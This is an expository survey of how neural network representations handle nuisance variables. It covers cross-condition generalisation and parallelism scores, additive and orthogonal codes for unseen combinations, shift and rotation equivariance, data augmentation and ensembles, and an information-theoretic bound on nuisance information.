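A network can recognise a Thunderbird from any side without neurons that are invariant to viewpoint. The last layer scores each car model with a weighted sum w · z of the activations z. A change of viewpoint that adds a vector v to the activations leaves the score unchanged if w · v = 0. The representation can therefore keep information about viewpoint, as long as viewpoint and car model change the activations in different directions. This avoids the loss of accuracy that full invariance can cause when the nuisance helps to interpret the rest of the input.

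### Four cars in the plane

Suppose a representation has only two activations, so each image is a point in the plane. A linear classifier learns to tell Lancers from Thunderbirds using only front views, then classifies side views. In every row of the table, the front views are at (0, 0) for the Lancer and (2, 0) for the Thunderbird. The max-margin boundary is the vertical line halfway between them, so the classifier labels any point with a first coordinate above 1 as a Thunderbird.

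| | Lancer, side | Thunderbird, side | Side views classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallelogram | (0.5, 3) | (2.5, 3) | both |
| Slanted parallelogram | (1.5, 3) | (3.5, 3) | Thunderbird only |
| Twisted | (3, 3) | (3, 1) | Thunderbird only |

In the first row, the step from Lancer to Thunderbird is (2, 0) in both views, and the step from front to side is nearly at right angles to it. In the slanted parallelogram, the step between cars is the same in both views, but turning a car to the side also moves it 1.5 units towards the Thunderbirds, which takes the Lancer across the boundary. In the twisted arrangement, the step between cars is (2, 0) from the front and (0, −2) from the side, so the direction learned from front views is useless for side views.

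A linear probe trained on all four points would separate Lancers from Thunderbirds, and front from side, in all of these arrangements. In the twisted one, the first coordinate minus the second is 0 for both Lancers and 2 for both Thunderbirds, and the second coordinate separates front from side.

*The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) uses two measures that do show the difference. Cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP) is the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on some conditions and tested on others, averaged over the possible choices of training conditions. Here the conditions are the four combinations of car and view. CCGP for the car is 100 percent in the first arrangement and 50 percent, or chance, in the other two.

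The parallelism score is the cosine of the angle between the steps v₁ and v₂ that separate the two classes under different conditions:

(v₁ · v₂) / (‖v₁‖ ‖v₂‖).

With more than two steps, Bernardi and colleagues average the cosine over all pairs of steps. They try every way of matching the conditions in one class with those in the other and keep the highest average. The score is 1 for both parallelograms and 0 for the twisted arrangement. The slanted parallelogram shows that parallel steps are not enough for generalisation. Bernardi and colleagues note that the steps for different variables should also be roughly orthogonal, and that noise around the points must not tilt the boundary too much.

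### Decoding without transfer

Bernardi and colleagues developed these measures for recordings from two monkeys that had learned how to respond to four images in each of two contexts. The context switched without warning every 50 to 70 trials. A linear classifier could decode the context with about 90 percent accuracy both from one prefrontal area just after an image appeared and from another area around the time the image appeared. But CCGP was at chance in the first case and about 80 percent in the second, so decoding accuracy alone could not distinguish the two codes.

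CCGP for context was also 7 to 11 points lower on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. Decoding accuracy fell by a similar 5 to 7 points, but those estimates were much noisier and the drop was not statistically significant. The recordings are therefore weak evidence that behaviour depends on CCGP more than on decodability.

They found the same gap in an artificial network, which they trained to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was above 4. Eight digits can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. Linear classifiers could decode all 35 divisions from the last hidden layer, with an average accuracy of 96 percent, but CCGP was clearly above chance only for the two divisions the network had learned to report.

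A purely additive code, in which each variable contributes its own vector, could not support all 35 divisions. The textbook chapter *Generalization, geometry, and causality* gives a more flexible form,

φ(x, e) = f(x) + g(e) + ε ψ(x, e),

where x is the input, e the context, and ψ a term that depends on their combination. When ε is zero, the steps are exactly parallel. But a linear readout then can't answer a question such as whether an image shows either a Thunderbird from the front or a Lancer from the side.

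A small interaction term makes this possible. Let the label y and the nuisance n each be +1 or −1, and let the representation be (y, n, c·y·n). The steps between labels are (2, 0, 2c) at one nuisance value and (2, 0, −2c) at the other, so the parallelism score is

(1 − c²) / (1 + c²).

With c = 0.3 the score is 0.83, and a readout trained at one nuisance value still works at the other, as it does for any c below 1. The answer to the question about combinations can now be read from the third activation. But the values for its two answers are only 0.3 times as far apart as the values for the two labels on the first activation, so less noise can obscure the difference.

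### Training on many tasks

The digit network developed transferable codes for the two variables it had to report. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, tested how this depends on the number and kind of tasks. They scrambled five continuous variables into a sparse code with about 200 dimensions. A linear classifier trained on this code with half the range of one variable lost most of its accuracy on the other half. They then trained a network on the same code to perform several binary tasks. Each task was to determine which side of a random plane the five variables lay on.

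When the network was trained on a single task, its representation collapsed onto one line. With eight tasks, classifiers for new divisions of the variables were more than 90 percent accurate in the half of the space they had not been trained on. With nine tasks, linear regression could also recover a variable's value in that half, with an R² (the share of the variance that the predictions explain) above 0.8.

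The reason is that the answers to many such tasks are correlated. If x is the list of D variables, A a matrix with one row for each of the P tasks, and r(x) the representation, a linear last layer W minimises

½ ‖sign(Ax) − W r(x)‖².

The correct answers sign(Ax) mostly vary along about min(P, D) dimensions, so training strengthens about that many dimensions of the representation. When there are more tasks than variables, the easiest way to solve all the tasks together is to represent the variables themselves. This makes an additive code likely but doesn't guarantee one.

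The tasks must also share the same variables. Johnston and Fusi created tasks by dividing the space into boxes and assigning each box to a class at random, which made the answers to different tasks almost uncorrelated. Networks trained only on these random tasks did not learn a transferable code. Networks trained on 15 of the original tasks still learned one when they also had to learn more than 45 of the random tasks.

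The effect also occurred with pictures of chairs and flat shapes. Readouts of position and size or rotation transferred poorly when trained on the features of an ordinary image classifier, but much better after a few added layers had learned many tasks. For flat shapes, the readouts also transferred to shapes that the added layers had not been trained on. For chairs, only the coarser classifications transferred well.

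Madan and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Their networks with a shared representation for category and viewpoint did worse on unseen combinations than separate networks did, but they had only two tasks and were never trained on the test combinations. In Johnston and Fusi's main experiments, the network was trained on the whole space, and only the readout was limited to half of it. The monkeys had likewise experienced every condition many times. High CCGP shows that a readout can generalise once the network represents each combination in the right place, but the network may not do this for combinations it was never trained on.

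### When the encoder misplaces a new combination

Suppose an encoder, the part of a network that computes the representation, places a red square at (0, 0), a red heart at (2, 0) and a blue square at (0, 2). An additive code would place a blue heart at (2, 2). But if training included no blue hearts, the encoder may place one at (0.5, 2), and a readout that is perfect on the other three will classify it as a square. The error comes from the encoder rather than the readout, even though the code was orderly for every combination in the training data.

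Methods for learning disentangled representations aim for a code of this kind, usually with a separate activation for each factor. In 2021, Montero and colleagues tested whether such methods generalise to unseen combinations and values of the factors, using images of flat shapes and rendered rooms. According to Schott and colleagues, the 2021 study mainly examined how well the models reconstructed images, and found limited generalisation. Reconstruction also depends on the decoder, which turns the representation back into an image, so a poor reconstruction does not show that the encoder represented the input incorrectly.

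Schott and colleagues therefore tested encoders. They compared 17 approaches. Four learned disentangled representations with little or no supervision, and 13 learned directly from labels, three of them after pretraining on photographs. Each model had to predict every factor of an image. The score was again R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the factor's mean, and negative for worse ones. The table gives the median score of the 17 approaches on each dataset. "Composition" means unseen combinations of familiar values, and the last two columns are for values between and beyond those in training. The figures for the flat shapes come from a version with rotations of less than a quarter turn, since a square looks the same after a quarter turn.

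| | In-distribution | Composition | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Rendered rooms | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.46 |
| Generated faces | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Objects on a robotic finger | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

Models had almost no trouble with unseen combinations in the rendered rooms. Schott and colleagues suggest that this is because the floor, walls and object are always in about the same place, so a model can read each colour from a fixed spot. With the robotic finger, the model first has to find the object. Models did about as badly on synthetic images of the finger as on real photographs, so photographic detail did not cause the poor results.

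The disentanglement methods did not solve the problem. On unseen combinations of objects on the robotic finger, they scored between −0.17 and 0.11, while the other approaches scored between 0.04 and 0.49. Across datasets and splits, more disentangled representations tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.63, but the relationship varied.

Schott and colleagues tested whether the readout caused the failure by training the same kind of readout on the true factors instead of a learned representation. It scored at least 0.996 on every split, even when they flipped the signs of the factors. A disentangled code is therefore sufficient if it remains disentangled on the test images. The learned codes did not, and the theoretical guarantees behind some of the methods cover only the training distribution.

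These scores may overstate the problem for nuisance shifts, because the models had to predict every factor. When only one factor had an unseen value, the models tended to predict its value as too close to the training average, but their predictions of the other factors were nearly as accurate as usual, though more variable. If the unfamiliar factor is a nuisance, an error in predicting it doesn't matter. This analysis covered unseen values but not unseen combinations, so the low scores on combinations are harder to explain this way.

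### Objects and their backgrounds

Keeping the nuisance is most useful when it is sometimes informative. A blurred white shape on a desk is probably a keyboard, but a clear butterfly should be recognised on any background. In *Adaptive Contextual Perception*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2023) built tests for both situations. They pasted objects from ten classes onto ten coloured backgrounds or ten kinds of scene, and paired each class with one background in most of the training images. One test placed clear objects on random backgrounds. The other kept the usual backgrounds but distorted the objects with blur, fog and other corruptions.

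Across 170 models for each dataset, those that did better on images with random backgrounds did worse on images with distorted objects, with correlations of −0.94 for colours and −0.88 for scenes. Methods designed to ignore the background, including IRM and group DRO, improved accuracy on the first test but reduced it on the second. Part of this trade-off comes from the design of the tests. In the distorted images, the background always matched the class, so a model could have scored 100 percent using the background alone.

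In principle, one readout can do well on both tests if it can weight the object and the background separately. Suppose a clear object adds 4 to the score of the correct class, and a badly blurred, slightly misleading one subtracts 0.5. The background adds w if it is the usual one for that class and subtracts w if it belongs to another class. The readout then classifies a clear object on the wrong background correctly if w is below 4, and a blurred object on its usual background correctly if w is above 0.5, so any w between 0.5 and 4 works for both. A fully invariant representation forces w to zero, so the readout misclassifies the blurred object.

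Ying and colleagues call a representation factorised when it encodes the object and the background in orthogonal subspaces. They measured factorisation with linear probes and two geometric methods. To measure how heavily a representation weights the object relative to the background, they swapped one or the other and compared how much the representation changed. Models with more factorised representations and a suitable weighting tended to do better on both tests. Manipulating the representations directly also affected accuracy, which suggests that the relationship is causal. They then trained models with extra images that had random backgrounds or no object. This raised accuracy on one of the two tests, while on the other, accuracy was about the same as that of strong existing methods.

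They also propose that factorisation is necessary for using context this flexibly. Their experiments support the weaker claim that it helps, since testing a finite set of models can't rule out other solutions.

### How an additive code fills in missing combinations

If a representation is additive, a few combinations determine all the others. Write the representation of shape i in colour j as z = u_i + v_j. Then

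z(blue ellipse) = z(blue square) + z(red ellipse) − z(red square),

so three familiar combinations fix the position of the fourth. Uselis and colleagues, whose grids leave out some cells in every row and column, prove that two training combinations for each value are sufficient for perfect accuracy on all the rest when the representation has this form. With 100 shapes and 100 colours, that is 200 of the 10,000 combinations. The chain of additions works only if the training cells connect. If half the shapes appeared only with half the colours, and the other shapes only with the other colours, nothing would fix the distance between the two blocks.

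The theorem assumes that the encoder also represents unseen combinations additively, which standard training doesn't guarantee. When Uselis and colleagues trained image networks from scratch on data with few values and combinations, the networks learned spurious features. With moderate variety, the features distinguished the values but were not additive. They became additive only when variety was high. This helps to explain why variety improved accuracy on unseen combinations in their experiments and in those of Madan and colleagues.

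Kernel regression, which predicts from similarities between inputs, can be used to study cases between the two extremes. (Lippl and Stachenfeld use kernels in a more general theory of when structured representations lead to generalisation to new combinations.) Suppose there are two labels and two nuisance values, and training includes three of the four combinations. Two inputs have a similarity of 1 if they share both label and nuisance value, a if they share only one, and 0 if they share neither. An additive code with one unit for each label and one for each nuisance value, scaled to length 1, has a = 0.5. A code with a separate unit for every combination has a = 0.

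| Similarity a | Prediction for the missing combination (correct label +1) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 0.4 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 1 |

The prediction has the right sign for any a between 0 and 0.5, so the classifier can classify the missing combination correctly without an exactly additive code. But the margin shrinks quickly as the code becomes less additive, and other influences, such as class imbalance, can then outweigh it.

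An additive code can also produce a confident wrong answer when the task depends on combinations of factors. On the product task of Abbe and colleagues, a linear readout of such a code gives −3 for the missing combination instead of +1, much as their networks did. An additive code suits nuisance shifts because the label, by definition, does not depend on the nuisance.

### When linear, orthogonal codes are necessary

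Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, ask the reverse question: if a model does generalise to unseen combinations, what must its representation look like? They consider k factors with two values each, a fixed encoder, and a linear readout for every factor, trained by gradient descent with cross-entropy. The readouts must meet two main requirements:

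- **Transfer:** readouts trained on any permitted set of combinations classify every combination correctly.
- **Stability:** readouts trained on different permitted sets give the same class probabilities for the same input.

The permitted sets are either all sets of 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, just over half the total, or all sets containing only one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single factor. With ten factors, these sets contain 513 or 11 of the 1,024 combinations, respectively. Uselis and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the representation must be a sum of one vector per factor, and changing different factors must move it in orthogonal directions. They also prove that such a code is sufficient in this setting.

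The proof relies on the fact that gradient descent moves towards the max-margin classifier. The first parallelogram of cars shows why stability requires orthogonality. With two factors, every permitted set contains three of the four points. If the side view of the Lancer is missing, the boundary between the cars is the vertical line at 1. If the side view of the Thunderbird is missing, the boundary is parallel to the line joining the two Lancers. Both boundaries classify the missing view correctly, but they assign different probabilities to the same image. In a rectangle, the boundary is the same whichever corner is missing. Orthogonality is therefore necessary for stable probabilities, though a classifier can still be accurate when the parallelogram is somewhat slanted.

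Large pretrained models only partly have this structure. Uselis and colleagues tested models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families on images with known factors. They first restricted the representations to the directions used by linear probes and rescaled them so that a few large directions would not dominate. They then estimated a vector for each factor value by averaging the centred representations of all images with that value, and measured how much of the variation the sums of these vectors explained. The sums explained roughly 40 to 60 percent, compared with 12 to 42 percent for a random baseline, and every model exceeded the baseline on every dataset.

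The steps for different factors were also close to orthogonal, with an average cosine of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Linear probes trained on a tenth of the combinations classified other combinations more accurately when the model's representations were more additive. These combinations were new to the probes, but similar ones may have appeared in the encoders' pretraining data. As in Johnston and Fusi's work, the result is mainly about how well a readout transfers.

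High accuracy on unseen combinations does not show that a network has such a code. In *Out-of-distribution generalisation is hard* (Dimitriadis and Samothrakis, 2025), networks had to redraw a coloured shape after moving or rotating it. One network was designed to copy whole rows and columns of pixels, and it redrew every image correctly for unseen combinations of shape, colour and movement. It failed on the hardest combinations when it had to rotate the shape, and Dimitriadis and Samothrakis found no reusable code for the factors in its last hidden layer. This does not contradict the theorem, which applies to linear readouts that succeed with every permitted training set. The network produced whole images and had to succeed with only one training set, so being designed to move rows and columns was enough.

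## Invariance from architecture and from augmented data

Designers who know in advance that a transformation is a nuisance can build the invariance into the architecture or train on transformed copies of the data, which is called augmentation. Most image networks do both. They use convolution to handle shifts and random cropping to supply shifted copies of the training images, but moving a photograph by one pixel can still change their predictions.

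### Shifts, pooling and subsampling

A convolution computes each output from nearby inputs, with the same weights at every position. For a one-dimensional signal x and weights w, the output at position i is

r_i = Σ_k w_k x_{i+k}.

Because the weights don't depend on i, shifting the signal by one place shifts the output by one place. Convolution is therefore equivariant to shifts, and so is a ReLU applied at every position. The sum or average of the outputs over all positions is the same wherever the pattern lies, as long as none of it crosses the edge. This holds for any pattern, including ones the network has never seen, and the kernel proof about average pooling relies on this invariance.

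Most networks also subsample, keeping only some of the outputs, such as every second one, to save computation. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) shows how this breaks the invariance. The table adapts one of the paper's examples, in which the weights (1, 4, 6, 4, 1) blur a signal with a single spike.

| Step | Spike in fourth place | Spike in third place | Totals |
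|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | (0,0,0,1,0,0,0) | (0,0,1,0,0,0,0) | 1 and 1 |
| Every second value of the signal | (0,0,0,0) | (0,1,0,0) | 0 and 1 |
| Blurred signal | (0,1,4,6,4,1,0) | (1,4,6,4,1,0,0) | 16 and 16 |
| Every second value of the blurred signal | (0,4,4,0) | (1,6,1,0) | 8 and 8 |
| The same after subtracting 5 and applying a ReLU | (0,0,0,0) | (0,1,0,0) | 0 and 1 |

Without blurring, subsampling misses the spike in the fourth place. Blurring spreads the spike out, so the kept values have the same total in both cases. By the sampling theorem, one can reconstruct a signal from its samples if the sampling rate is at least twice the signal's highest frequency. Azulay and Weiss prove that when the signal can be reconstructed, the total over the samples is proportional to the total over all positions. But the ReLU in the last row turns the smooth bump back into a spike, and the total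 depends on position again. Blurring before subsampling (antialiasing) is therefore enough to remove this dependence in a linear system, but not in a neural network.

Azulay and Weiss tested six standard networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. One version of ResNet-50 changed its top prediction for 14 percent of the images when the researchers moved the cropping window by one pixel. The figure was 29 percent when they shrank the photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. For another version, the figures were 6 and 20 percent. Antialiased networks still changed their top prediction about 15 percent of the time in the second test.

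The problem grows with depth because each subsampling step makes the later layers more sensitive to shifts. Classifiers trained on the early layers changed their answers less than 5 percent of the time. One of the networks subsamples by a factor of 60 in each direction, so its architecture guarantees exact invariance for only one in 3,600 shifts. When Azulay and Weiss removed subsampling from a small network for CIFAR-10, the network became perfectly invariant and its accuracy stayed at roughly 80 percent. The extra computation makes this impractical for larger images.

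In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) repeated the test on newer models, this time choosing the most harmful one-pixel shift for each image. To test the representation, they used it to find each image's closest match among about 1,300 images of the same class. The shift changed this match for 38 percent of images with DINOv2 and 43 percent with open-CLIP, two models trained on very large image collections. DINOv2's predicted class changed for only about 7 percent of images.

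They also tested a convolutional network designed to be exactly invariant to cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the other. Its closest match still changed for about 10 percent of images. When a real camera turns, new pixels come into view at the edge, and the guarantee of invariance doesn't cover them.

### Rotation-equivariant networks

The same idea works for rotations. Suppose a filter responds to a bright area above a dark one. An ordinary convolutional network has to learn separate filters for the other orientations of this edge, while a rotation-equivariant network applies four rotated copies of the same filter. If the total responses of the four copies to an image are (5, 0, 0, 0), a quarter turn of the image changes them to (0, 5, 0, 0). The responses shift by one place, which is equivariance, and their sum is still 5.

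Later layers combine the four sets of responses with weights that depend only on relative orientation, so the whole network stays equivariant. Such networks usually pool over orientations only at the end, because pooling after the first layer would lose information about how the parts of an object are turned relative to one another.

Tracking orientations takes memory and computation, since a network with eight orientations stores eight feature maps for each filter. *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks* (Vadgama, Islam and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for points in 3D space that needs less of both. Its filter weights depend only on the distance between points, so the filters need no rotated copies, but they can't respond to direction. On images, the guarantee is exact only for quarter turns, which map the pixel grid onto itself. Other angles require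 interpolation between pixels, which introduces small errors.

### What augmentation guarantees

Augmentation leaves the architecture alone and instead minimises the average of

L(f(g·x), y)

over training images x and transformations g, where L is the loss and the label y stays the same for every g. Full augmentation uses every transformation of every training image. In practice, networks usually receive a randomly chosen transformation each time an image comes up.

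If the loss gets close to its minimum, the network classifies the transformed copies of its training images correctly. But the loss doesn't depend on any other images. The copies of an image also don't need to have similar representations, as long as they all fall on the right side of the decision boundary.

The networks that Azulay and Weiss tested had trained on random crops, so they were as likely to see an image as the same image shifted by one pixel. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the prediction for test photographs that closely resembled training photographs, but it did so nearly 30 percent of the time for the least typical ones. ImageNet photographs are strongly biased in how they frame their subjects. Almost all the Tibetan terriers, for example, appear in close-up with the face in the centre, so a network can fit them by learning invariance over a narrow range of sizes and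 positions.

*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) reports that larger models, more data and better training methods improved equivariance more than antialiasing did. However, the models were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and the gap was larger for out-of-distribution images.

### Measuring departures from equivariance

Accuracy doesn't reveal how a network achieves its invariance. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, therefore measure a network's departure from equivariance directly:

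E = (1 / (|D| |G|)) Σ_x Σ_g m(f(g·x), g·f̂(x)).

Here D is a set of images, G is a set of transformations and m is a distance. To measure invariance, f̂(x) is set to the average output over all transformed copies of x, and g leaves this average unchanged. For feature maps that should rotate with the image, f̂(x) is f(x). The score is zero if every output is what it should be.

For representations, they divide the score by the average distance between the representations of different images. If an image and its rotated copy have representations at 0 and 2 on a line, each is 1 away from their average. If different images are 10 apart on average, the score is 0.1. Without this division, making all activations ten times larger would raise the score tenfold, although the last layer could undo the change. For class probabilities, m is the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

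Kvinge and colleagues trained two kinds of network to recognise digits. The first were ordinary convolutional networks trained with random rotations, and the second were rotation-equivariant networks with eight orientations. Both kinds were more than 98 percent accurate. The researchers then measured the invariance of these networks, and of untrained ones for comparison, on digits and on less familiar images, including noisy digits, handwritten characters from other alphabets and greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs.

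| | Invariance of the representation | Invariance of the class probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | lowest by far | highest by far |
| Trained with rotations | close to the highest | lowest |
| Rotation-equivariant | highest | in between |

The untrained networks score well in the last column because they barely respond to their input, much like a neuron that never fires. Kvinge and colleagues warn that the same insensitivity could explain apparent invariance in trained networks when the images differ greatly from the training data.

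The ranking also depends on the distance measure. With a measure that compares only the directions of the representations, the ordinary trained networks scored as more invariant than the rotation-equivariant ones. The ordinary networks did so by moving different images further apart, rather than by bringing rotated copies closer together.

The two kinds of trained network compute their outputs differently. Training with rotations did not make the feature maps of ordinary networks more equivariant, and these networks' invariance seemed to come from their final layers. Kvinge and colleagues also trained AlexNet, an older convolutional network, with rotations and found no sign of filters that were rotated copies of one another. They call this test preliminary because it compared only single filters.

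### One network or the average of many

In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023), Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues conclude that data augmentation does not produce genuine invariance. They trained small fully connected networks on digits at four orientations. Networks trained with augmentation were 94.0 percent accurate, compared with 94.6 percent for networks with built-in invariance. But rotating an image considerably changed the class scores of the networks trained with augmentation. Half the squared distance between the scores before and after rotation averaged 98.6 for these networks and zero for those with built-in invariance.

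Different orientations of the same digit often had representations that were far apart but still within the region for the right class. The parts of the image that most influenced the answer also changed with orientation, so the networks had apparently learned separate features for each one. When Moskalev and colleagues gradually blended the digits with pictures of clothing, the augmented networks' predictions quickly became less invariant, even with a slight blend. Penalising changes in the scores kept them stable, but it reduced accuracy by six points and made the networks less sensitive to every kind of change in the input.

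Two theoretical papers seem to contradict this conclusion. In *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, Gerken and Kessel (2024) prove that full augmentation gives exact equivariance on every input, including inputs unlike the training data. Their theorem is about an ensemble, which averages the outputs of many networks trained from different random starting weights.

For infinitely wide networks, this average follows the kernel formula f(x) = Σ_i α_i k(x, x_i). In a fully connected network, the similarity k between two images stays the same when both are rotated by the same angle. Rotating x therefore has the same effect on its similarity to a training image x_i as rotating x_i the opposite way. With full augmentation, the training set also contains this rotated version of x_i, with the same label and the same α. Rotating x then only reorders the terms in the sum, so f(x) stays the same.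 This holds at every stage of training and for any x.

Nordenfors and Flinth (2024), in *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, show that an ensemble can learn equivariance without infinite width or full augmentation. In a simple example, the input is two numbers and the nuisance swaps them. A linear network with initial weights (3, 1) computes 3x₁ + x₂, which changes after a swap. Random initialisation is equally likely to produce the mirror image, with weights (1, 3), and the average of the two networks, 2x₁ + 2x₂, is invariant. Training on data in both orders keeps the networks mirror images of each other, so their average stays invariant even when neither network is.

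The general proof covers finite networks trained by stochastic gradient descent with random augmentation. It has two main conditions:

- Transforming the starting weights must not change their distribution. The usual Gaussian start satisfies this.
- The architecture must include the transformed version of every network it can represent. A filter whose shape changes after a quarter turn breaks this condition.

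These results are compatible with those of Moskalev and colleagues, who measured single networks. Both proofs allow each network to depend strongly on orientation, as long as the differences cancel when the networks' outputs are averaged. Incomplete augmentation doesn't explain the apparent disagreement, because Moskalev and colleagues also drew their training rotations from all four orientations. The second theorem implies that averaging the outputs of many of their networks should remove most of the error.

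In a physics task with a small grid of spins, Gerken and Kessel found that rotating unfamiliar inputs changed the predictions of single networks by 82 percent of a typical energy, but changed the average prediction of a large ensemble by only 0.8 percent. They also trained networks on rotated pictures of clothing and tested them on digits. The table shows the average number of rotated copies of a digit, including the original, that received the same prediction as the original.

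| | Of 4 rotations | Of 8 rotations | Of 16 rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation without an ensemble | 3.41 | 6.73 | 12.77 |
| Augmentation with an ensemble of 100 | 3.85 | 7.72 | 15.24 |
| Rotation-equivariant network | 4.00 | 7.71 | 15.08 |

The ensemble matched the rotation-equivariant network except on quarter turns, where the equivariant network is exact. A finite ensemble is only approximately invariant, and its error falls roughly as the inverse square root of its size. The theorems also hold before training, when the ensemble average contains no information about the label. They therefore don't establish whether the invariant answer is right, and neither do the low scores of Kvinge and colleagues' untrained networks.

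Averaging a single network's outputs over all rotated copies of the test image also gives exact invariance for a finite set of rotations. In *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026), networks with augmentation alone never reached the target error that an equivariant model reached, but adding this averaging at test time closed the gap. The equivariant model already averaged over rotated inputs, so without test-time averaging the augmented networks had less information about each test image.

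### Comparisons at scale

In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) tested whether built-in equivariance matters less when data and computation are plentiful. They compared a standard Transformer with one equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts in 3D space, training both to predict how colliding objects move. They varied the training computation from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations and adjusted model size and training length for each budget. The equivariant version had about half the error across this range. According to their fitted curves, the standard version's error fell from about 2.3 to 1.8 times the equivariant version's as computation increased, but the difference between the curves' slopes was within the margin of error.

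With computation held fixed, the standard Transformer fell further behind when there was less data. Augmentation closed this gap when training repeated the same data thousands of times. Augmentation made no difference when each example appeared only once, since the data was already varied enough.

These results come from a single task, and the largest compute budget was about a millionth of what the largest language models used at the time. Brehmer and colleagues measured compute in theoretical operations, but two models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time, and the equivariant model ran less efficiently on existing hardware.

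Vadgama and colleagues compared versions of one architecture on molecules, 3D shapes and human motion. More constrained equivariant models did better when their symmetry matched the task, and making the less constrained models larger did not fully close the gap. In *On the Equivariant Learning of the Q-tensor Order Parameter* (2026), a smaller physics study, augmentation improved every ordinary network, but the equivariant ones still did better.

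*Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) compares equivariance with data augmentation on QM9, a standard set of small molecules, using the same architecture and settings for both. The equivariant model improved faster as data increased, but the augmented model was sometimes more accurate when data were scarce. One would expect the opposite if equivariance mainly made up for missing data.

Designers of large scientific models have recently moved towards augmentation. As Santos-Escriche and colleagues describe, AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, dropped the built-in equivariance of AlphaFold 2, and several other models have followed. Augmentation gave similar performance with simpler code and less computation. These models are Transformers, which easily learn symmetries that preserve angles, and most of the relevant symmetries are of this kind.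 Augmentation may work less well for other architectures and transformations.

These comparisons measure error on test data that resemble the training data, so they don't show whether an invariance also holds on unfamiliar inputs, which is important for nuisance shifts. In the smaller experiments, augmented single networks did worst on unfamiliar inputs.

### When the invariance is wrong

Both approaches assume that the transformation never changes the correct answer. Half turns break this assumption because they turn a 6 into a 9. If the rotated 6s match the 9s exactly and the two digits are equally common, a network invariant to half turns can't be more than 50 percent accurate on them. Augmenting the training data with half turns has the same effect.

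Augmentation can be limited to safe transformations, such as rotations of up to 30 degrees. Exact invariance can't be limited this way, because if the output stays the same after a 30-degree rotation of any image, it also stays the same after six such rotations, which make a 6 look like a 9. For digit recognition, the imperfect invariance that augmentation produces is therefore an advantage.

Orientation can also help predict the label without determining it. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) found that objects had strongly preferred orientations in every benchmark dataset it examined, yet augmentation clearly reduced test performance on only one, ModelNet40, a collection of 3D object models. Such a loss may be worth accepting if orientations will change after deployment, because a network that relies on the usual orientation can look accurate until they do.

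Vadgama and colleagues point out that an invariant network can't represent a task whose answer depends on orientation unless it receives the orientation as an extra input. The line under the 6 or 9 on a billiard ball gives this kind of information by showing which way up the digit is. In their experiments, supplying a reference frame consistently improved performance.

Networks can also become invariant to changes that matter without anyone intending it. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues showed that they could alter the class-specific content of almost any digit or ImageNet photograph without changing a network's hidden activations. They attributed this partly to the cross-entropy loss, which does little to make a network use more features of a class once a few are enough to predict the label. The networks that used only the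 digit in pairs of digits and photographs had become too invariant to the photograph in the same way.

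## Which properties of a representation predict accuracy under a shift

A network can have too little invariance or too much, so the amount of invariance does not determine its accuracy after a shift. Developers who want to predict that accuracy before the network is used in new conditions have to rely on familiar data, which rules out some of the measures discussed so far. The neuron scores of Madan and colleagues, for example, average activity over a grid that includes the held-out combinations, so they describe a success or failure only after it has happened. Other proposed predictors include the amount of information in a representation and the geometry of its classes. The baseline for all of them is in-distribution accuracy, which developers measure anyway.

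### A bound on nuisance information

Achille and Soatto prove that a representation z that keeps little information about the image x must also keep little about nuisances. Their result has two main conditions. First, z keeps all the information that x has about the label y, so I(z; y) = I(x; y). Such a representation is called sufficient. Second, the nuisance n is independent of y and affects z only through x. Then

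I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(x; y).

One can derive this in three steps:

- The network computes z from x, so z can't contain more information about the label and nuisance together than it does about x: I(z; x) ≥ I(z; y, n).
- The information about both splits into two parts: I(z; y, n) = I(z; n) + I(z; y | n). The last term is what z adds about the label once n is known.
- Because n is independent of y, knowing n can't make z less informative about the label, so I(z; y | n) ≥ I(z; y). By sufficiency, I(z; y) = I(x; y).

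Together these give I(z; x) ≥ I(z; n) + I(x; y), which is the bound.

For ten equally common digits, the label carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If a sufficient representation contains 5 bits about the image, at most 1.7 of them can be about clutter, stroke thickness and everything else that is independent of the digit. If it contains only 3.3 bits, it can't contain any information about nuisances. Achille and Soatto also show that the information about some nuisance comes close to this bound, and reaches it when the image fully determines the label. In that case, the sufficient representation with the least information about the image is also the least sensitive to nuisances. A training method could therefore encourage invariance by penalising information about the image, even if the nuisances are unknown.

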